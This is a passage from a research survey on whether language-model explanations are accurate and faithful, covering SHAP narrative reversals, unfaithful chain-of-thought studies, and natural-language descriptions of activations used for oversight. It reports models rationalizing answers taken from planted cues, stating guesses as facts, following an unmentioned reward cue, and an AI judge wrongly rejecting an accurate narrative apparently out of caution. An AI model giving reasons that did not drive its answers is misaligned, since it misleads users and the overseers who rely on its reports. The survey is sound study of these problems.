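Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the models corrected claims that contradicted what they already knew. Simple copying errors are a poor explanation, because they should be about as common with true tables as with reversed ones. But the models may have been matching the predicted outcome instead of relying on prior knowledge. The prompt stated the predicted probability, and the published description of the reversal mentions no change to it. If the probability stayed the same, the reversed contributions conflicted with it, and restoring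 some of the original directions would have made the narrative more coherent.

The student data give some support to the common-sense explanation. The models restored the direction of past failures most often, and it is hard to explain how having failed more classes could help a student pass. The corrections also mostly went in the intuitive direction, but this is weak evidence. The researchers point out that the sign of a contribution depends heavily on whether the input is above or below average, so most corrections could only have gone one way.

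Unaltered tables provide a better test. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and admission to law school. They had five language models explain 100 decisions of each kind, using the three most important factors in each. Of the sign errors, which reverse a factor's effect, 86% presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the decision.

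Random copying errors would produce this figure only if about 86% of the factors had been favourable. The published rates imply that at most about 47% were, because the model ministral-14b reversed at least 51% of the favourable factors but got only 23.8% of all directions wrong (23.8/51 ≈ 47%).

Individual cases suggest that models follow both common sense and the stated outcome. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. The model gpt-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, saying that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". It got 36% of directions wrong on this dataset, and random errors at that rate would have reversed only about 14 of the 39.

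The outcome seems to matter more in the student data. A predicted failure risk of only 10% was enough to send a student to remedial classes, and in a third of the cases all three main factors pointed towards passing. In those cases, two Mistral models, ministral-14b and mistral-large-2512, presented strengths as risks. Some students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past". These students' records didn't seem to justify the decision, although nothing in them was counterintuitive.

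Reversals were much more common in the small models, as the averages over all four datasets show:

| Model | Main factors mentioned | Sign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| ministral-14b | 94.3% | 76.2% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 97.0% | 71.2% |

A developer who looked only at coverage would see little difference between these models and would rank gpt-4o-mini above ministral-14b, even though gpt-4o-mini reversed the direction of more effects.

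### Who receives the reversed explanations

Reversals that depend on particular input values affect some groups more than others. In the promotion data, 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. As a result, gpt-4o-mini gave the right direction for the most important factor to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. An employee who reads that they were denied a promotion because of limited experience may decide to wait a few years, even though their experience had helped their case.

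The model could make this error without information about an employee's group. It was right for 34% of younger employees and 67% of older ones, a similar gap, and when Van den Bulck and colleagues changed only the younger employees' label to older, their figure barely changed, at 32%. Removing age and sex from the prompt would therefore not solve the problem. Using a more accurate model might, since claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 showed no significant group differences in rank, sign or value accuracy, though with 100 cases per dataset the study could have missed small differences.

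### Checking narratives against the table

Most reversals are easy to repair when there is an answer key. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) built a system in which a language model extracts the ranks, directions and values from a narrative. Ordinary code compares them with the table and reports which factors are wrong and how, and a language model then revises the narrative. He and Martens started with a set of 100 narratives, the worst of four that DeepSeek-V3 had written. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both extractor and writer, the number of narratives with at least one error fell from 30 to 3 after two revisions. Sign accuracy rose from 0.958 to 1.000.

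The same extractor guided the revisions and produced the final scores, so some of the gain may come from wording that was easier for it to parse. He and Martens found signs of this for rank, which leaves more room for ambiguity than direction does. Some apparent rank errors disappeared once the writer described the order of importance more clearly.

Their review of the original errors also found more cases where the narrative followed common sense instead of the table. In one, the lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the narrative presented it as a disadvantage. He and Martens also tried adding a model that suggested ways to make the narratives more coherent, and it sometimes proposed reversing a factor's effect to fit common sense. The two versions of the system with this model still had 28 and 25 narratives with errors at the end. The added model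 mostly harmed the order of importance, however, and sign accuracy still improved to about 0.98.

Asking a language model to judge accuracy directly, without code to compare the signs, is less reliable. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o grade narratives against SHAP tables. At first it regularly missed wrong directions when the values were right. After the researchers told it to check directions and reason step by step, its grades agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 narratives. That figure is probably optimistic, because they had adjusted the prompt on the same 50 narratives, only 8 of which had a wrong direction.

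The improved judge also rejected a narrative that accurately reported the table, which showed that a mushroom's broad gills and lack of odour had raised its predicted chance of being poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that the judge was being cautious about a dangerous subject. It may also have checked the narrative against prior information about mushrooms instead of the table.

### Correct features, wrong interpretation

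Most explanations can't be checked against a table, so people have to judge whether the directions are right. In *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked six language models whether texts were written by a person or a machine, and why. Three of the researchers then judged a sample of the explanations. GPT-4o correctly identified 78 of 100 human-written texts, but 37 of its explanations for those 78 were wrong. It gave 64 correct answers for machine-written texts, 13 of them with wrong explanations.

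The opposite mismatch also occurred. GPT-4o gave 58 wrong answers across the two groups of texts, and the judges accepted its explanations for 10 of them. Ji and colleagues say that in such cases the explanation identified the right reasons but the model still chose the wrong label.

They sorted the wrong explanations into three types. An explanation relies on inaccurate features if the features are vague, superficial or misread, and it contains a hallucination if it cites features that the text doesn't have. "Incorrect reasoning" means that the model correctly identified relevant features but misinterpreted them, which is the closest of the three to a reversed direction. When the answer was right but the explanation was wrong, the errors divided up as follows:

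| Model | Inaccurate features | Hallucinations | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 88.8% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.1% | 6.3% | 3.6% |

The figures for inaccurate features combine four narrower categories. Incorrect reasoning was rare by this count, and it was as common as hallucination only in GPT-4o.

The count probably misses many reversals, though. One example of an inaccurate feature is an explanation that treats grammatical mistakes, such as "were" instead of "was", as a sign of machine writing. Ji and colleagues object that human-written texts are more likely to contain such mistakes. The explanation therefore cites a real, relevant feature but gets its direction wrong. The published breakdown doesn't show how many other inaccurate features were of this kind.

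When the answer was also wrong, the breakdown has no category for incorrect reasoning. Inaccurate features made up 81% to 90% of those errors, and hallucinations made up the other 10% to 19%. These are the cases where a reversed direction could have caused the wrong answer, so the study provides little evidence of how often that happens.

### What the choice of words reveals

Relevance is more useful when a model's mistake changes which evidence it mentions, as in Patil's study of DeepSeek-R1. The study covers words that count against a label as well as words that support it. As with SHAP, each word has a signed contribution, which here is its weight in a simple classifier multiplied by a measure of its prominence in the text. For each text, Patil took up to five of the strongest words on each side.

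The table shows the average share of these words that the explanations mentioned. The last column averages the two shares to approximate a relevance score that ignores direction.

| Task | Model's answer | Supporting words | Contradicting words | Both, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity types | right | 0.515 | 0.120 | 0.318 |
| Entity types | wrong | 0.302 | 0.211 | 0.257 |
| News topics | right | 0.534 | 0.154 | 0.344 |
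| News topics | wrong | 0.472 | 0.247 | 0.360 |
| Film reviews | right | 0.277 | 0.130 | 0.204 |
| Film reviews | wrong | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.205 |

On all three tasks, explanations of wrong answers mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones than explanations of right answers did. Most of this information is lost when a score combines both kinds of words without their signs. The combined score is still higher for right answers when the task is to sort entities into types, but it is almost the same for right and wrong answers on film reviews and slightly higher for wrong answers on news.

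How much the signed result means depends on which label the words count against. Patil variously describes it as the label DeepSeek-R1 chose, the label the simple classifier chose and the true label. If it was the true label, the result is nearly automatic, because a model that mistakes a business article for a technology article will naturally cite words like "software", which count against "business". The same is largely true if it was the classifier's label, as long as the classifier is usually right. The result would be more surprising if the words counted against the label DeepSeek-R1 chose, because the model would then be citing evidence against its own answer.

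Patil also checked whether these words affect the model's answers. DeepSeek-R1 classified 85.4% of the news articles correctly after random words were removed. Removing contradicting words instead raised accuracy to 87.7%, and removing supporting words lowered it slightly, to 84.8%. The model therefore seems to respond to the words, although one would expect removing evidence against the right label to help.

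The result has a practical use even on the least surprising reading. A developer can train a simple classifier with little compute and use it as a second opinion. If a language model's explanation relies on words that the classifier associates with a different label, a person should review the answer. This check would not help with the bond question, because the rival answers use the same vocabulary.

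## Faithfulness: self-reports that name the right considerations

Researchers can check a model's explanation of a SHAP table against the table. A model's explanation of its own answer, called a self-report, usually can't be checked this way, so researchers have to find out indirectly whether the stated reasons decided the answer.

A model can write a sensible self-report without any record of what decided its answer. A student who copied "the price falls" from a neighbour can still explain the fall by comparing coupons, and the explanation will look just like one from a student who worked it out. Language models learn from text that contains many such explanations, so a model that takes its answer about the bond from an expert's remark can still give the usual reasons.

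### Planted cues

The best-known way to catch this is the biased-prompt test, which goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. Researchers add a cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. If the answer changes when they remove the cue, the cue affected the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed that models can use their written reasoning to rationalize answers they got from superficial cues. The planted expert opinion in *What Would Falsify It?* is a recent version of the test.

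A cue that sways a model's answer can be unrelated to the question's subject. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes prompts with a black square next to the correct answer in each example question and next to a wrong answer in the final question, which the model must answer. If a model follows the squares but its explanation discusses only the subject matter, the explanation leaves out what decided the answer.

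The test only works when the cue changes a model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this is becoming less common, so the test will have less to measure over time. That depends on the cue, since the planted expert opinion still changed many answers.

Results with planted cues also may not carry over to ordinary use, which *Lie to Me* (2026) treats as a separate and broader question. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on general benchmark questions.

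### Asking the question both ways round

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They asked pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is X longer than Y?" and "Is Y longer than X?", where exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. A model that answers yes to both has justified a wrong answer.

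One pair asks about two novels, *The Great Hunt* and *House of Leaves*. Typical responses from Gemini 1.5 Pro ran as follows:

| Question | *The Great Hunt* | *House of Leaves* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is *The Great Hunt* longer? | about 800 pages | about 700 pages | yes |
| Is *House of Leaves* longer? | about 600 pages | about 700 pages | yes |

Both explanations compare page counts, which is the right thing to compare, and both conclusions follow from the counts. A reader who saw only one explanation would have no reason to doubt it. But the model gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in 7 of 10 responses to the first question and about 600 in all 10 responses to the second.

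In another pair, the model reversed a rule instead of changing a fact. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to decide which of two Californian ZIP codes, 94531 or 95148, was further west. When asked whether 94531 was further west, it sometimes argued that ZIP codes increase from west to east, which would make the answer yes. When asked the same about 95148, it sometimes argued the opposite. It used such a rule in only five of the 20 responses, but the direction it gave always supported answering yes.

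Arcuschin and colleagues collected 4,834 pairs about 29 properties, including release dates, areas and latitudes, and mostly chose obscure subjects. They sampled ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
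- The question it did worse on was one where the correct answer went against that leaning.

The first condition excludes plain false beliefs. A model that firmly believed *The Great Hunt* had 800 pages would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Both answers would be wrong, so there would be no gap in accuracy between them.

An AI judge then sorted the unfaithful pairs by whether the model had changed its facts, switched to a different kind of argument, or kept the same reasoning but failed to reverse its final yes-or-no answer. A pair can show more than one of these patterns, so the last three columns can add up to more than 100%.

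| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Changed facts | Switched argument | Failed to reverse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51% | 78% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% | 45% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% | 28% | 46% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99% | 19% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 36% | 76% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 88% | 41% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14% | 8% | 94% |
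| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68% | 22% | 32% |

The other seven frontier models and settings all had unfaithfulness rates below 0.5%, including DeepSeek R1 (0.37%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.14%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short period of extended thinking (0.04%). The last figure makes the model look more faithful than it is, because it often declined to answer. It gave at least one response without a clear answer to 27.1% of the questions. When it was allowed to think for much longer, that share fell to 6.5% and its unfaithfulness rate rose to 0.25%.

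Ambiguous questions may account for some of the remaining cases. When one of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter for ambiguity, 2% were still ambiguous. In one pair that counted as unfaithful, sources give areas from 27 to 59 square kilometres for the city of Mérida. Ambiguity could explain much of an unfaithfulness rate below 0.5%, but it can't explain a rate of 13%.

It is harder to show that these models settled on an answer first and then found reasons for it. The wording of a question might instead affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts might then produce the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but give two reasons to doubt that it fully explains the results. In a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model switched its argument without changing its facts. They also trained linear predictors on Llama 3.3 70B's activations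 (the lists of numbers that represent its internal state) from before it had written any reasoning. The predictor that performed best, out of many layers and positions, explained about 67% of the variation in how often the model answered yes to different types of question. Because of that selection, the figure is probably somewhat too high.

A self-report can also present a guess as a fact. When asked whether the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran* came before or after another film, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking changed its answer when the question was reversed. When asked directly for that film's date, without extended thinking, it replied that it had no specific information. On the comparison, it acknowledged its uncertainty in 32% of its thinking traces but never in its final responses. Users therefore saw a confident comparison of two dates, one of which the model didn't know.

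### Predicting the model's answers to altered questions

Simulation tests measure whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do. The reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer an altered question. The researchers then ask the model the altered question and compare its answer with the prediction.

In the bond example, suppose the model copied the expert's opinion but wrote the usual explanation about competing coupons. Raising the market rate to 6% instead of 5% would not reveal the copying, because the explanation and the expert's opinion both still imply that the price falls. If the researchers changed the expert's opinion to "the price rises", a reader who trusted the explanation would still predict "falls", but the model would answer "rises". A simulation test can therefore catch a true explanation that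 wasn't the model's reason, but only if the researchers change the part of the question the model relied on.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 said a BLT, a bacon sandwich, was hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly was not hard to find.

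Chen and colleagues had language models write altered questions for each explanation. Human annotators judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. The main score was

precision = (altered questions where the model gave the implied answer) / (altered questions with an implied answer).

If an explanation implies answers to six altered questions and the model gives five of them, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or about 83%. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision averaged about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were not clearly more precise than those written after it, although one might expect them to reveal more about the model's reasoning.

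Precision was also almost unrelated to plausibility. For each question, Chen and colleagues compared four explanations, two from each model, and had people rate them for factual correctness and coherence. On average, these ratings correlated with precision at only 0.012. Two people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.388, so the ratings weren't random, but they didn't reflect how useful an explanation was for prediction. The BLT explanation shows how this can happen, since it is coherent and its facts about Morocco are right.

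The near-zero correlation probably understates the connection. Each explanation had ten altered questions, but only about 59% of the altered questions had an implied answer, so each precision score rested on about six predictions. Four explanations of the same question may also differ little in plausibility. But the result doesn't support the idea that developers can make explanations more predictive by choosing the ones people like.

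### The positive case

Chen and colleagues described a precision of about 80% as low. They did not measure how well a reader could have predicted the model's answers without the explanation, so their results don't show whether the explanations helped. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds this comparison.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues used seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who leave their jobs. Each model read a short description of a case, made a yes-or-no prediction and explained it. In six of the datasets, the altered question was another real case that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Five language models stood in for human readers. They predicted the first model's answer to the altered question, once with its explanation and once without, but always knowing its original answer. The score, normalized simulatability gain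 (NSG), is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, so

NSG = (0.8205 - 0.7250) / (1 - 0.7250) = 0.347.

The average gain was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models would behave, which is evidence against dismissing self-reports altogether.

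How much of this information came from the model's knowledge of itself is another matter. Mayne, Kang and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If self-explanations worked only by reporting what had happened inside the model, an outsider's explanation should have been of little use. It was nearly as good:

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
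|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Mayne, Kang and colleagues emphasize the difference between the columns, which was statistically significant for every family, and take it as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own reasons. But the outsider's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the predictive value seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which any capable model can write. Such an account predicts behaviour well only when models decide on sensible grounds.

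In some cases, all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation. This happened in 15.1% of cases for Qwen3-0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma 3 1B, the two smallest models in the study. For frontier models the rate was about 7%, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 6.4%. The explanations did not necessarily cause all of these errors, because the definition includes cases where every predictor would also have been wrong without the explanation.

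A clear example comes from Moral Machines, a dataset of dilemmas about self-driving cars. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Under that principle, the car should still continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The principle is relevant to the dilemma, but the gender of the pedestrians seems to have decided the answer. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have affected the results.

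Average NSG on Moral Machines was only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. The Gemma 3 models' explanations made predictions on Moral Machines worse, with an NSG of -30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

This study altered only the features in each description, but the cause of an answer can be anywhere in a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues had AI agents look for unexpected behaviour, mostly in responses to real users' prompts, and then edit the prompts to find out what caused it. One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. For the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, claiming, for example, that it ran from 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs a and b, only 1 of 30 responses was wrong.

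The names had apparently misled the model. An explanation about rounding and random fractions would have been relevant to the program but would not have helped anyone predict the effect of new names. Tools that describe a model's activations in words did not improve such predictions either.

### Asking what would change the answer

One can ask the model itself what would have changed its answer, instead of having a reader predict its behaviour. For example, if a model predicts that a patient has heart disease, a doctor might ask how low the patient's blood pressure would have to be for the model to predict no heart disease. The model's reply is a self-generated counterfactual, which is easy to test by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

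Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on simplified data about income, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset had only two to four features, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every possible combination of feature values and find the smallest change that would alter each prediction.

When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed far more than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 changed its prediction every time, but on the house data its edits exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of 42% of the distance between the two most different houses. When it had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest one possible, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. This shows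 that o3 associates larger houses with higher prices, but not how large a house must be before o3 predicts a price above $1.5 million.

When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models mostly changed too little. On the income data, the average share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest sufficient change in more than 32% of cases on any dataset. Random variation in the predictions doesn't seem to explain the failures. When Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the income prompt in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

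These self-reports can name the right factor and the right direction but get the amount wrong. For example, a patient might lower their blood pressure to the figure the model gave without changing the prediction.

### Tampering with the reasoning

The tests so far alter the question. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, altered the reasoning instead. They let a model answer a question normally, then ran it again with a flawed argument for a different answer already inserted at the start of its reasoning. The model counts as faithful on that question if it meets three conditions:

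- In the normal run, the reasoning, any further explanation and the answer support the same conclusion, or the text openly identifies the reason for a change.
- The same is true of the run with the inserted argument.
- The inserted argument changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer.

Suppose a model correctly answers that the bond's price falls, and the researchers then insert "Higher rates make the old bond more attractive" into its reasoning. If the model continues from that claim and concludes that the price rises, it is faithful by this definition. If its reasoning accepts the claim but it still answers "falls" without comment, it is unfaithful, because the written reasoning did not lead to the answer.

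The definition seems too strict in a third case, where a model points out the inserted error, explains it and returns to "falls". This is probably the best response, but it fails the last condition because neither the model's conclusion nor its answer has changed.

The benchmark has 7,186 questions in seven areas. Han and colleagues tested 12 open models and counted only cases where the inserted argument opposed the model's original conclusion. The models were unfaithful in 49.7% of these cases, mostly because the text after the insertion was inconsistent. The share of faithful cases ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. Across areas, it was lowest in programming (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%), and highest in legal questions (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that models silently correct errors more often in mathematics and programming, where a single wrong step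 prevents a correct result. The strict treatment of open corrections may also lower the scores there.

Training also affects faithfulness. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning to training on example responses lowered the share of faithful cases, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. This kind of reinforcement learning mainly rewards a correct final answer in the right format, so a model can earn the reward even if its reasoning supports a different answer.

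### Faithful reports of bad reasoning

None of these tests measures whether the reasoning is good. A model passes RFEval if it follows the inserted error to a wrong answer. After Han and colleagues accounted for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09, with a 95% interval from -0.14 to 0.31. In the study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG at 36.5%, while the far more capable Claude Opus 4.5 reached 28.4%.

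A model that reasons backwards about bonds could get perfect faithfulness scores even if all its answers about the direction of bond prices were wrong. Suppose its reasoning relies on the false premise that higher market rates raise the prices of existing bonds, and every explanation states that premise. A reader could use the explanation to correctly predict its answers to ten altered questions about rates and prices, for a precision of 1. The model would also pass the reversed-question test, because it would consistently answer yes when asked whether higher rates raise prices and no when asked whether they lower them.

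## Identification and truth: text descriptions of a model's internal state

A model's self-report may leave out what decided its answer, so researchers also look at its activations while it works. These are lists of numbers, so several groups have trained other models to describe them in English. The descriptions usually get the topic right, but their claims can still be false, and the best-known training method barely tests whether they are true.

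### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method developed at the AI company Anthropic for describing a model's activations in text. An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation.

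If h is the activation, z the description and ĥ(z) the rebuilt activation, the loss that training tries to minimize is the average squared distance between the two activations:

L = E ‖h - ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes descriptions, and training favours those from which the reconstructor gets closer to h. To report how well this works, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained,

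FVE = 1 - L / E ‖h - h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.50, and the reconstructor reduces this to 0.15. The FVE is then 1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

These formulas don't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

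An activation oracle also describes an activation in text, but it does so by answering a question, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. It is trained on examples with known answers. The question makes the output more focused, but the oracle can also use it to guess the answer, much as the bond question supplies vocabulary for its answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. An NLA gets no question, so an unexpected theme in its output is better evidence that the theme came from the activation.

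### Right theme, wrong details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was reading, and anyone with the text can check them. Most of these false claims still fit the text's theme. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of Korea's Joseon dynasty. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details.

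Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read the descriptions for themes rather than rely on individual claims. They give more weight to a claim if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring words, since recurring claims were more often true. This advice is sensible for identifying the topic of a model's internal state, but less useful for identifying the direction of an effect, because the theme is "the effect of higher rates on an old bond's price" whether the price is described as rising or falling.

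Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured both identification and truth in four NLAs that Anthropic had released. An AI judge that saw only a description had to answer questions about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment and grammar, and pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Then a judge that could see the source text checked each claim in the description.

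| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column uses a strict standard, since a claim can lack support in the text without being false. Even so, a reader can match a description to its text almost perfectly when most of its claims are unsupported. In one case, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was revealing someone's real name, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

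On-topic errors like these may survive training because they help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but among the false claims, deleting those related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. The wrong annals, for example, still point towards Korean history. Both trends were noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, the rate of false claims rose as reconstruction improved.

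The activation may also lack the details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property directly from an activation. After correction for guessing, the probes recovered the gist of a text about three times as accurately as specific facts. A verbalizer that must write several specific-sounding snippets about such an activation will have to make some of them up.

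### Evidence that the descriptions carry real content

The descriptions are still more than plausible guesses about a subject. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the language of the coming answer long before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

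Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can contain information that a model has but can't easily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of these questions, it did better reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than reading the text itself.

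Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing a description could change a model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break between them, the NLA description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed every reference to the rabbit rhyme into one about a mouse, including "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

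Δ = ĥ(edited description) - ĥ(original description)

Adding a scaled version of Δ to the model's activation at the line break made the line end in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" about half the time. Some of the resulting lines were odd.

The word "mouse" appeared in the edited text, so the edit might just have made the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. Its prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Adding the resulting difference made the model give odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit did not mention any particular answer, so the model seems to have responded to the changed relation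 between even numbers and reward. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Telling a true description from a false one

Someone who uses a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to oversee a model needs to know whether its descriptions are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that training does not require this. Training compares each activation rebuilt from a description with a single target, so the description never has to rule anything out. The paper therefore distinguishes identification, which is telling which activation a description belongs to, from discrimination, which is telling true descriptions of the same activation from false ones.

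To compare the two, Denamganaï used an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 conversations. Testing people on this scale was impractical, so the NLA's reconstructor replaced the human reader. It rebuilt an activation from each candidate description and chose the description whose rebuilt activation had the higher cosine similarity to the real one.

For identification, each true description was compared with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. It won all 320 comparisons. For discrimination, another language model rewrote the true description to make one claim false, keeping at least 96% of the wording. In one conversation about legal compliance, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". These altered descriptions are close to matched reversal pairs, although most change a detail rather than a direction. An AI judge checked that the meaning had changed,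 which left usable altered descriptions for 35 conversations. Against these, the true description won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

Under the usual assumptions, choosing correctly between two items 60.2% of the time corresponds to a d' of √2 × z(0.602) = 0.37. This is close to the d' of 0.36 for the imaginary reader who accepted every on-topic explanation of the bond.

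The false rivals identified activations about as well as the true descriptions did. When Denamganaï used them to pick the right activation out of 40, the choice was correct 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the true descriptions.

### Why reconstruction tolerates a small false change

The cost of an error is the extra angle it puts between the rebuilt activation and the real one:

| Change to the true description | Added error |
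|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim falsified | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims still true | 1.78° |
| Replaced by the description of another activation | 23.86° |

By this measure, slightly rewording a true description worsens its score about 30 times as much as making one of its claims false.

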